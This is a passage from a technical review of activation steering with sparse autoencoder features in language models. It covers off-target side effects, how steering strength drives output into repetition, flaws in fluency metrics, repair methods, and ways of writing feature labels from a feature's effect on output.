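In Anthropic's study, steering the pro-life feature within the usable range preserved general specificity, since MMLU accuracy held up, but it moved answers on a related political topic by more than 20 points. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports a similar contrast across several steering methods and three models, where reasoning changed by less than 2% but social behaviour and normative judgment changed much more. Reducing one type of bias could also make another worse. Reasoning benchmarks are often used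 to test for side effects, but they may be among the tests least likely to reveal them at moderate steering strengths.

An average score can hide side effects even on the target topic. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypical outputs as intended in models that had only been pretrained, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

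### Faulty features, real links and narrow labels

An effect is off-target if the feature's label didn't predict it, whatever the cause. The feature may mix two concepts that the model keeps separate, or the model itself may connect them. The label may also be too narrow for a feature that represents one broader concept. Each explanation suggests a different fix, but all three can produce the same steered text.

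*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) reports that single SAE features affected several values and that most of the patterns held on new questions. This repetition can rule out chance, but it doesn't identify the cause. A faulty feature would also produce consistent side effects, because its decoder direction is the same every time.

Steering with random vectors of the same length is a useful control. If a random vector lowers mathematics scores or makes the model choose option C as much as the refusal feature does, the damage comes from the size of the vector and has little to do with refusal. Results for the philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini suggest this explanation, although that feature was not a random direction.

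If an off-target effect comes from a fault in the feature, researchers should be able to remove it. They could train a wider SAE and check whether the unwanted concept moves into its own feature, as happens with hedging. They could also find the unwanted concept's direction by another method, subtract it from the decoder direction and steer again. If the gender feature then affects gender bias but no longer affects age bias, hedging is a good explanation. If both effects shrink together, the model probably represents the two kinds of bias in overlapping ways.

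If the link is in the model, it should appear without the SAE. The abortion and immigration prompts are evidence of this kind. So is the link between pleural effusion and atelectasis, which often occur together in patients. A model that learned from real reports would be less accurate if it treated the two as unrelated. *Stories in Space* (2026) predicts side effects from the way a model organises its concepts. Steering towards one concept also shifted the model's beliefs about others, and a linear model could predict the size of the shifts for concepts it had not been trained on.

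Researchers can check whether a feature's label is too narrow by measuring the feature's activity on the off-target topic. In the Llama audit, the "exposure to hazards" feature was also active on the exposure of a photograph, which was enough to explain its effect on text about cameras. The pro-life feature apparently wasn't active on immigration, so its activation label is less likely to be too narrow. But a broader description of its effect, such as "socially conservative positions", might still be correct. If it is, amplifying the feature should also change answers about same-sex marriage, which a researcher could test on new questions.

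The pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers is probably due at least partly to a real link in the model. The gender feature's effect on age bias is harder to explain, because Durmus and colleagues' prompts covered only abortion and immigration. Texts about discrimination often mention gender and age together, which could have led the model to connect them or the SAE to mix them.

Steering the telephone feature may make the report mention a pneumothorax because the two appear together in the training reports. A pneumothorax can be urgent, so a radiologist who finds one might well telephone the doctor and mention the call in the report. Bouzid and colleagues could test this by counting how often the two occur together in the training reports. Even if the two are linked, the steered report would be no more accurate, because the patient in the X-ray would still not have a pneumothorax.

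## How the effect changes as steering strength rises

The damage from steering depends heavily on its strength, as with the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. In general, weak steering hardly changes the text, and stronger steering makes the model write about the concept in normal sentences. Beyond that range, the model repeats words or phrases, or produces strings of words without grammar. The usable range can be narrow. In the Llama audit, text steered with a coffee feature went from readable to incoherent between strengths 5 and 8, and Claude 3 Sonnet kept its accuracy only at factors between −5 and 5.

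Researchers have found a similar pattern with several kinds of steering. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), two kinds of steering vector made the concept more prominent in Qwen 2.5 7B's output as strength rose. Beyond a certain point, the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently, so a combined score peaked at moderate strength. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), steering a model towards each of seven types of question produced a closer match as strength rose, but fluency and format suffered at high strengths.

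High strength can also distort the measurement. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), the intended shift in a model's answers grew steadily with strength, but at the highest setting only 72% of the answers in one test and 77% in the other were in a usable format. The results for that setting therefore leave out the answers that steering damaged most.

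### The geometry of a large push

Let h be the residual stream vector at one token, with length |h|, and suppose steering adds a vector of length α at right angles to it. Since most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, this is usually a good approximation. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the length of the steered vector relative to the original, and the cosine of the angle between the two:

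length ratio = √(1 + (α/|h|)²)

cosine = 1 / √(1 + (α/|h|)²)

If h has a length of 840 and α is 1,000, the steered vector has a length of about 1,306. That is about 1.55 times the original length, and the cosine is 0.64. These numbers are typical of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with a feature for philosophy of mind. Their measurements are close to what the formulas give for a length of 840:

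| Size of push | Length ratio, calculated | Length ratio, measured | Cosine, calculated | Cosine, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,500 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The match is slightly puzzling, because 840 is the average length on tokens that Qwen generates, but the measured ratios are averages over the prompt, where the average length is 1,577. A few very long vectors in the prompt could explain this, since they would raise the average length a lot but have little effect on the average ratio.

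The change in direction affects the next block more than the change in length, which normalisation removes. After rescaling, what the model had computed about the prompt is only 64% as large as before, while the component along the steering direction is 77% of the vector's length. The later layers therefore receive more of the steering direction than of the prompt. Those layers were trained on vectors from ordinary text, in which no single feature dominates this much. Researchers call a vector outside the usual range off-manifold, and nothing in training ensures that the model will handle it sensibly.

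### Why one word can take over

The way logits become probabilities helps explain why overdriven text so often repeats a single word. Suppose each unit of steering strength raises the logit of token z by a fixed amount m_z. If ℓ_z is the token's logit without steering, its probability is proportional to exp(ℓ_z + αm_z), and it changes with strength at this rate:

dp_z/dα = p_z (m_z − m̄)

Here m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its m_z is above this average. But steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high m, so the average keeps rising and eventually exceeds every m_z except the highest. The probability of most tokens that steering favours at first will therefore peak and then decline.

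For example, suppose the next token can only be "the", "Paris" or "E", the start of "Eiffel". Their logits are 6, 2 and 0, and each unit of strength raises them by 0, 2 and 3:

| Strength | "the" | "Paris" | "E" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 26.0% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 4.7% | 95.2% |

At a strength of about 2, the model could write about Paris in normal sentences, because all three tokens would still be plausible. At a strength of 5, it would write "E" nearly every time, even where grammar required something else.

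*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves this pattern for a simplified model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept. Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at a lower strength than tokens within it. Between those peaks, words for the concept are still becoming more likely while unrelated words are becoming less likely, and no single word dominates yet. The peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts, so no single strength is best for all of them. The paper also tests its predictions on eleven real language models.

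In a real transformer, normalisation stops the logits from rising without limit. But at extreme steering strength, the prompt has almost no influence, so the model makes nearly the same prediction at every token, which also leads to repetition.

### The Eiffel Tower experiments

An attempt to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on an open model shows that the range of usable strengths can be narrow and can differ between prompts. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature in layer 15, about halfway through the model, whose top-activating examples were clearly about the Eiffel Tower. When the prompt was "Who are you?", strength 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and strength 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, strength 8 had no obvious effect, and strength 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

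To look for the best overall setting, they tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. As in AxBench, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the harmonic mean combined these scores, a, b and c, into one:

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

If any of the three scores is zero, the harmonic mean counts as zero, so an unreadable answer scores zero overall even if it mentions the tower often.

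At low strengths the model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. At higher strengths the concept score began to rise, and the scores for fluency and following instructions fell abruptly. At still higher strengths the concept score also dropped, because the output had become "E E E E E". The best results came at a strength of about half the typical length of the residual stream vector in that layer, which was roughly 15. By the formulas above, a push of that size makes the vector about 12% longer and gives it a cosine of 0.89 with the original.

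Even the best setting gave mediocre results. On 400 other prompts, it averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the three, averaged only 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told in its system prompt to mention the tower in every answer. That 0.44 is well below the harmonic mean of the three averages, which is about 1.0, so many answers must have scored zero on at least one measure, for instance because they were fluent but didn't mention the tower, or mentioned it in garbled text.

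The best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama was about twice its maximum activity of 4.77, and strengths above 20, or about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum. Claude 3 Sonnet may have been more robust because it is probably a much larger model. The multiples may also not be comparable, because one feature's maximum can be a larger share of the model's whole vector than another's. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is about a third of the vector's length, so ten times that would be about three times the vector's length. If the bridge feature's maximum was a smaller share of the length of Claude's vectors, ten times its maximum would have been a smaller change relative to them.

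Clamping the feature made the tower appear more often than adding the same amount did, without reducing fluency. Wu and colleagues had found clamping worse on Gemma, so the better method may depend on the model or the concept. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one. The experimenters suspect that the features were redundant, but noisy scores also made it hard to find the best combination of eight strengths.

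Prompting also did better in a broader comparison of target behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered text and about 88 for prompted text.

### A disclaimer feature and a collective "we"

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the kind of effect a feature has can change with steering strength, whereas the usual progression from no effect to breakdown involves a single effect that starts weak and becomes too strong. They argue that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength, which fills a single cell of a larger steering grid. The grid's columns are strengths, both positive and negative, and its rows are a single feature, several features steered together, and random directions of matched size.

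The clearest change was in Gemma 2 2B's AI disclaimer feature, number 3997. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered it at seven strengths on three open questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and collected 36 answers at each. They counted an answer as using a "we" voice if its first three sentences contained at least two plural pronouns such as "we", and more of those than of "I" and its forms:

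| Strength | Contains a disclaimer | "We" voice | Flagged as broken | Word variety, relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 0.36 |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% | 0.98 |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% | not given |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 1 |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | not given |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.89 |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.51 |

At a steering strength of −200, every answer used the "we" voice, compared with 5.6% without steering. One began, "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The change in voice was not caused by the text breaking down, since the text was about as varied as normal, and 88.9% of the answers repeated no five-word phrase and passed a minimum standard of word variety.

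At that strength, 61.1% of the answers still contained a disclaimer, so many must have combined one with the "we" voice. The decline in disclaimers fits the label, since a negative strength suppresses the feature, but the label gave no reason to expect that the model would start to write as a group. Someone who tried only positive strengths would not have seen this, because Gemma already gave a disclaimer in nearly every answer and amplifying the feature left that rate unchanged until the text began to break down.

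The same test on Qwen gave a more surprising change but less readable text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had labelled feature 26221 as an AI disclaimer too, and steered it on questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 answers at each strength:

| Strength | Contains a disclaimer | Flagged as broken | Word variety, relative to unsteered | Answers that remained intact |
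|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Amplifying the "disclaimer" feature made disclaimers rarer. At a strength of +500, the model wrote philosophical musings such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. But only 12 of the 96 answers met the standard for intact text, and most went on to repeat the same phrases.

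The original label may also have been poor. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed the feature's top unsteered examples to two instances of Claude Opus 4.7, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. Amplifying a feature for introspective reflection should make a model more contemplative, so the change at +500 is weaker evidence of two distinct effects than it seemed under the original label. The Claude labels do not explain why the steered model applied the same style to recipes and car engines, though many features carry their concept into unrelated text when amplified.

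Two other Qwen features made philosophical vocabulary more common as steering strength rose to +500. With the feature labelled as humans creating art, the share of answers containing such vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500. With the feature for metaphysical questions, the share reached 51.4% at +500 but fell to 1.4% at +1,000, where 88.9% of the answers were word loops or word salad. The fall came from the text becoming unreadable rather than from a switch to another subject, so a rise followed by a fall is meaningful only if the answers can still be read.

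### Fluency scores that miss the damage

In the Qwen results, an automatic check flagged none of the answers at +500 as broken, even though their word variety had fallen by more than half. The check flagged an answer only if it had fewer than 20 characters, contained the same word at least six times in a row, or contained the same character at least 21 times in a row. Checks of this kind are common in research on steering.

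A model can repeat itself endlessly without breaking these rules. For example, "I ponder on the nature of thought" written five times passes because no word follows itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore added a measure of word variety, the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The repeated sentence has 7 different words out of 35, a ratio of 0.2. They divide the average ratio by that of unsteered answers to the same prompts, because a recipe naturally repeats more words than an essay.

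A reliable test of fluency needs to measure both word variety and looping, because each can miss problems that the other detects. Steering three Qwen features together at +500 reduced word variety on practical prompts to 0.35 of normal, while the loop check still measured 0% breakdown. Steering the same features at −1,000 left word variety nearly normal, at 0.95, but the loop check flagged 30.6% of the text.

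Perplexity has a different weakness. It can miss repetitive junk, because repeated phrases soon become predictable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the unsteered Qwen model's average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For junk that began ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", surprise was only 1.3 times its normal value. For the contemplative answers it was 6.8 times normal, because the unsteered model would rarely write that way. A filter that removed all high-surprise text would therefore keep this junk and discard the answers in which steering had changed the model's voice.

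This is a problem for any method that chooses steering strength by perplexity alone. It affects Arad and colleagues' filter less, because it also discarded strengths that produced too many of the listed tokens. Measuring word variety can't detect varied nonsense, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set their threshold for intact text by inspection, without ratings from human readers.

### A search through fifty features

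To measure how common such switches are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 Qwen features most closely associated with introspective answers. They steered each feature at five strengths and generated 12,000 answers in total. They defined a switch before the run. Words typical of the feature had to become at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak, while the loop check flagged fewer than 10% of the answers and average surprise stayed below twice its normal level.

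The rule classified 38 features as having a steady effect or none, 11 as breaking down, and one as possibly switching from one effect to another. The possible switch was only to junk text about personal feelings, so no feature clearly switched.

This doesn't show that switches are rare. The rule would have rejected even the contemplative voice, because its surprise was too high and the words assigned to the feature became more common instead of less. In a second search, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen dropped the limit on surprise and looked for answers whose nouns differed most from normal. Model reviewers judged all ten top candidates to be broken text. At the strengths needed to change Qwen's style, the model was usually repeating itself already, so a second effect had little chance to appear in fluent text.

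Gemma and Llama stayed fluent over more of their tested range, but nobody has run the full screen on them. So the evidence for a switch at strengths where the output is still readable is one clear case in Gemma and one partial case in Qwen. Both involve how a model talks about itself, and features for facts or skills may behave differently.

### Pushes of the same size in different directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared features with random directions to test whether the damage from over-steering depends only on the size of the push. In Qwen, suppressing any one of the features for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers or wonder at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three at that strength, one recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and used invented codes in place of quantities.

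Part of the difference arises because steering the three features together moves the residual stream further than steering one at the same strength. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, so their sum is 1.91 times as long as one of them, and steering it at −500 moves the residual stream by about 955. A single feature steered at −1,000 is therefore a fairer comparison, and it produced text with placeholder codes in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the three together. These counts are small and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so it is plausible but not well established that the model can work without any one of the features but needs at least some of them.

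Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a clearer contrast when they steered Qwen along 50 random directions at −1,000, which changed the residual stream's length and angle by almost the same amount. Only 6 of 2,400 answers triggered the detector for placeholder codes, and three of those were false positives caused by ordinary abbreviations or words in brackets. They also suppressed five other sets of three features that were active on practical text. None of the 360 resulting answers contained placeholders, but 8% to 54% of the answers for each set showed other signs of breakdown.

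They repeated the comparison with random directions on two other models, using three features from each. "Broken" in this table means flagged by the loop check:

| Model and type of push | Three features: broken | Random directions: broken | Three features: word variety | Random directions: word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppression, all prompts | 4.2% | 8.5% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemma, amplification, practical prompts | 58.3% | 1.7% | 0.40 | not given |
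| Llama, suppression, practical prompts | 20.8% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

On Gemma and Llama, the features did far more damage than random pushes of the same size. On Qwen, random pushes did about as much general damage as the features, and the two differed only in the placeholder codes. The larger gaps probably arise because later layers respond strongly to directions the model uses and less strongly to most others. Length and angle are therefore useful warnings that a push is large, but they can't be used to predict how much harm it will do.

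In Llama, the difference between steering one feature and steering three mostly disappeared when the pushes were equally large. Suppressing one feature reduced word variety to 0.27, about the same as suppressing three. Word variety still differed under amplification, at 0.79 for one feature and 0.42 for three.

### Steering fewer tokens

Most steering methods add the same vector at every token, so the model never computes from an unmodified residual stream. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering only some tokens is enough. At each token, they add the vector with probability p and otherwise leave the residual stream alone. The vector combines the directions of ten SAE features that are more active on text with the target property than on neutral text.

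They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B continue toxic prompts less toxically, or continue neutral text with fear or sadness. Separate classifiers scored the results. On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70% kept over 75% of the gain in each emotion. The difference between the tasks was larger on Gemma:

| Probability of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
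|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 10% of tokens instead of 90% achieved nearly half the reduction in toxicity but only about 5% of the increase in fear. This may be because avoiding toxic words requires steering at only a few points, while a fearful passage has to introduce something to be afraid of and stay focused on it.

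Perplexity and the share of repeated three- and four-word phrases both rose with the proportion of steered tokens on Gemma's toxicity task. Since both measures rose, the drop in fluency is probably real. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried deciding once whether to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none of them. This had less effect at the same nominal probability, but it also steered fewer tokens. For an equal number of steered tokens, neither method was always better.

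The best strength tended to rise as the proportion of steered tokens fell, so stronger steering at fewer tokens can partly replace weaker steering at all of them. The main comparison doesn't show whether skipping tokens is better than lowering the strength, because Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strength for steering every token and kept it fixed as they reduced the proportion. A direct test would adjust both methods to have the same effect on toxicity or fear and then compare the fluency of their outputs.

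### Returning activity to its normal range

Eshraghi and colleagues also used three safeguards in all their main experiments. Norm preservation shrinks the steered vector back to its original length. Clamping here limits how far the vector extends along the steering direction. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens the model has already written. Together, on part of Gemma's toxicity task, the safeguards reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third.

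In the worked example, norm preservation shrinks the steered vector's norm from 1,306 to 840, but the cosine with the original remains 0.64 because scaling a vector doesn't change its direction. The next block would rescale the vector anyway. The benefit comes later, because whatever the following layers add to the residual stream is now larger relative to the steered vector. The limit on the steering direction does change the angle, but it does so by weakening strong steering.

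Eshraghi and colleagues say that the gains in fluency did not come from weaker steering, because they used the same steering strength with and without the safeguards. But shrinking or limiting the steered vector also reduces how much of the steering remains, so some of the improvement could still have come from weakening the intended effect. The repetition penalty avoids this problem because it acts only when the model chooses a token. In the Eiffel Tower experiments, combining a mild penalty with less random sampling made the text more fluent without making the tower appear less often. But the penalty can hide repetition while the activity inside the model remains abnormal.

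A more ambitious repair is to learn what normal activity looks like. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion residual stream vectors from ordinary web text. Such a network learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. To repair a steered vector, they first put its numbers on a standard scale and mix it with noise:

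noisy vector = 0.5 × steered vector + 0.5 × noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 20 steps. The added noise blurs the details that make the vector unusual but leaves much of its content, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about typical vectors. More noise would allow a stronger correction but would also erase more of the original vector, including information about the prompt.

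Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 randomly chosen SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered each feature at a range of strengths and had a language model judge how well the output fitted the feature's label on Neuronpedia. With the repair, the text matched the labels better at the same fluency. For a feature labelled as terms for scientific testing methods, the model looped on "the determination of the method" under ordinary steering, but with the repair it wrote a sentence about following an association of official testing methods.

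If a repair that doesn't use the label makes the output fit the label better, some of the original failures must have come from abnormal activity and not from a wrong label or an unsuitable feature. Luo and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but they don't estimate how many failures have this cause. Their method also treats each token separately, so it can't correct a combination of vectors that are each normal but never occur together.

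The repair takes roughly eight times as much computation as running Llama 3.1 8B itself, because the diffusion model has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per token. Weaker steering leaves less to repair. In tests with a smaller Llama model, the repair helped most when the added steering vector was at least as long as the average residual stream vector. This threshold is about twice the best relative strength in the Eiffel Tower experiments.

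*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with the correction built in. Before each feed-forward block, this model, the ParityTransformer, translates the residual stream into a small number of active features and discards the rest. If steering pushes the residual stream to an unusual value, later blocks should receive only the part that those features can express. When tested with Luo and colleagues' steering procedure, the ParityTransformer reached a highest concept score of about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer steered with an SAE, and its fluency fell more slowly as strength rose.

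Both concept scores are low if the scale again runs from 0 to 2. The largest ParityTransformer has only 1.3 billion parameters, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training one of that size costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary transformer with similar abilities. The ParityTransformer's features were better for steering than those of two kinds of SAE, but they were harder to label. Descriptions written from the features' activity scored 0.80 in a standard test of how well they predicted that activity, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for the SAEs.

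## Writing and testing labels by their effect on output

If the usual labels mislead because they describe what activates a feature, an obvious fix is to base labels on how the feature affects the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this on about 8,000 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and on 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared labels based on three kinds of evidence. GPT-4o mini wrote all the labels, so the differences come mostly from the evidence it received.

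### Evidence from inputs and from outputs

In the standard procedure, called MaxAct, the labelling model reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Most of the MaxAct labels came from Neuronpedia, where the labelling model had seen the top five examples.

VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction. The labelling model receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and summarises what they have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried the encoder's vector, which did worse, but they compared the two with a test of what activates the feature, even though VocabProj is meant to describe its effect on output.

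TokenChange runs the model. It takes 32 random passages of 32 tokens, clamps the feature at a high value m, and records how much each vocabulary token's logit changes:

Δ_t = average over all passages and positions of (logit of t with the feature clamped − logit of t without)

TokenChange gives the labelling model the 20 tokens with the largest average logit increases and the 20 with the largest average decreases. Because the later layers run as usual, TokenChange can pick up indirect effects that the logit lens leaves out. But averaging hides differences between contexts. A token whose logit rises by 6 in a tenth of contexts and not at all elsewhere has an average rise of 0.6, so it ranks below a token whose logit rises by 1 in every context.

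One of their examples is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but a user who turned the feature up because its label mentioned business would be surprised. A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, has a similar case from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", while the tokens it promotes are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to help the model write phrases like "election year". The pattern is the same as with "primary" and "school", except that here the logit lens shows the second word.

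Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 Gemma features to see how often they differ. They considered only labels that had passed both tests described below. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the VocabProj label was more general, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

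### What the methods cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every feed-forward neuron in Gemma 2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations with MaxAct, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ with TokenChange. The VocabProj figure is plausible because the method needs only one matrix multiplication per feature.

The compute estimate for TokenChange looks far too low. The MaxAct estimate covers 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. At the same compute per token, the TokenChange estimate would cover about 8,000 tokens, but amplifying one feature on 32 passages of 32 tokens already takes 1,024. MaxAct processes its text once for all features, whereas TokenChange needs a new run for each feature, so TokenChange should need more compute than MaxAct beyond about 3,000 features. TokenChange still takes little compute for checking the few features someone plans to steer.

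### A test for each side of the label

In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's peak activity is higher on average in the first five. This is lenient because one strongly activating sentence can be enough to pass, but a label fails if its feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences.

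The output test starts from three short openings, such as "I think". The model continues each opening with up to 25 tokens while the feature is clamped to each of four values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues produce two more sets in the same way with two random features. Gemini then reads the label and all three sets and picks the set that fits the label best, a choice that guessing would get right a third of the time.

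A strong push would make this too easy, and features differ in how hard one has to push them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore match the effect on the output instead of the clamping value, an idea they took from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p of the next token without steering to the probabilities q with it:

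KL = Σ_t p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The KL divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. Suppose the next token can only be "the" or "war", with probabilities of 90% and 10% before steering. Raising "war" to about 42% gives a KL divergence of 0.25, and raising it to just over 57% gives 0.5. These two divergences are the targets in the output test.

### How the labels did

Each cell below gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1 to 3 points either way.

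| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream SAE | Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, one label from the pooled evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
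| All three, separate labels joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Activation labels did worst on Gemma's feed-forward layers. Half of them passed the input test, but they scored 35.1% on the output test, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They did nearly as badly on the output test for Llama neurons. For these neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested activation labels from the research organisation Transluce, which had written several candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activity. These labels raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the output score rose only from 36.9% to 39.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

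Labels written from output evidence did better on the output test for Gemma and for the Llama neurons, by 2 to 9 points. On Llama's residual stream features, MaxAct labels passed 71.8% of the time, level with TokenChange and well ahead of VocabProj. On GPT-2 small's residual stream features, the three methods were within about a point of each other. These results don't support the paper's claim that the advantage of output-based labels holds across all models and feature types. So the mismatch between activation labels and steering effects is large in some models and SAEs and small in others, and nobody has explained why.

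Llama's MaxAct labels also did puzzlingly well on outputs and badly on inputs. This may be because the SAE keeps only the most active features at each token, so many features may have been inactive on all ten test sentences and failed the input test automatically. Neurons are nearly always somewhat active, so even an unrelated label should pass that test about half the time. The input scores are comparable within a column but not between columns.

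Combining evidence gave the clearest gain. For Gemma, the best combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test. No combination was best at predicting both a feature's activity and its effects. Writing one label from the pooled evidence worked better for activity, while joining the separate labels worked better for effects. The joined labels passed the input test for only 31.6% of Gemma's feed-forward features, compared with 50.4% for MaxAct alone. Combining doesn't always help, since VocabProj alone had the best output score for the Llama neurons.

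These percentages overstate how often the labels helped, because a judge guessing at random would pick the correct set a third of the time. Suppose the judge recognises the correct set for a share k of the features and guesses for the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/3. On this assumption, the MaxAct labels for Gemma's residual stream features helped the judge identify the correct set for about 24% of features, the VocabProj labels for 35% and the best combined labels for 50%.

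### Features that never activated

Output evidence needs no activating examples, an advantage that the scores don't capture. In some of Gemma's SAEs, up to 29% of the features were "dead", meaning that nothing in the text on Neuronpedia had activated them. MaxAct can't label them because it relies on activating examples.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and tried to activate each one with sentences that Gemini wrote from the output-based labels and with random combinations of the tokens on the feature's lists. They activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9.1% of the feed-forward ones. One revived feature had a VocabProj label about gaming. It activated on a line about choices in a branching story, and amplifying it made the model write about games and players.

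Most of the successes needed much less understanding than that, since in 73% of them the prompt was just the start-of-text marker followed by one token from the lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how often random tokens would have worked, so it is hard to know how much the lists contributed.

### Intervention scoring

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues had already proposed a way to score labels against steered text. They were looking for features that their activation-based pipeline described badly. One such feature, in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, made the model write words about reputation when active, but no simple description covered the text that activated it. Its activation label scored 0.6 on a test of telling activating passages from others, where a random label scores about 0.5. The low score makes some sense because the feature is active where a word about reputation is likely to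 come next, and many different sentences can lead up to such a word.

Their method, intervention scoring, measures how much more plausible a label becomes after one has read the steered text:

S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | unsteered text)]

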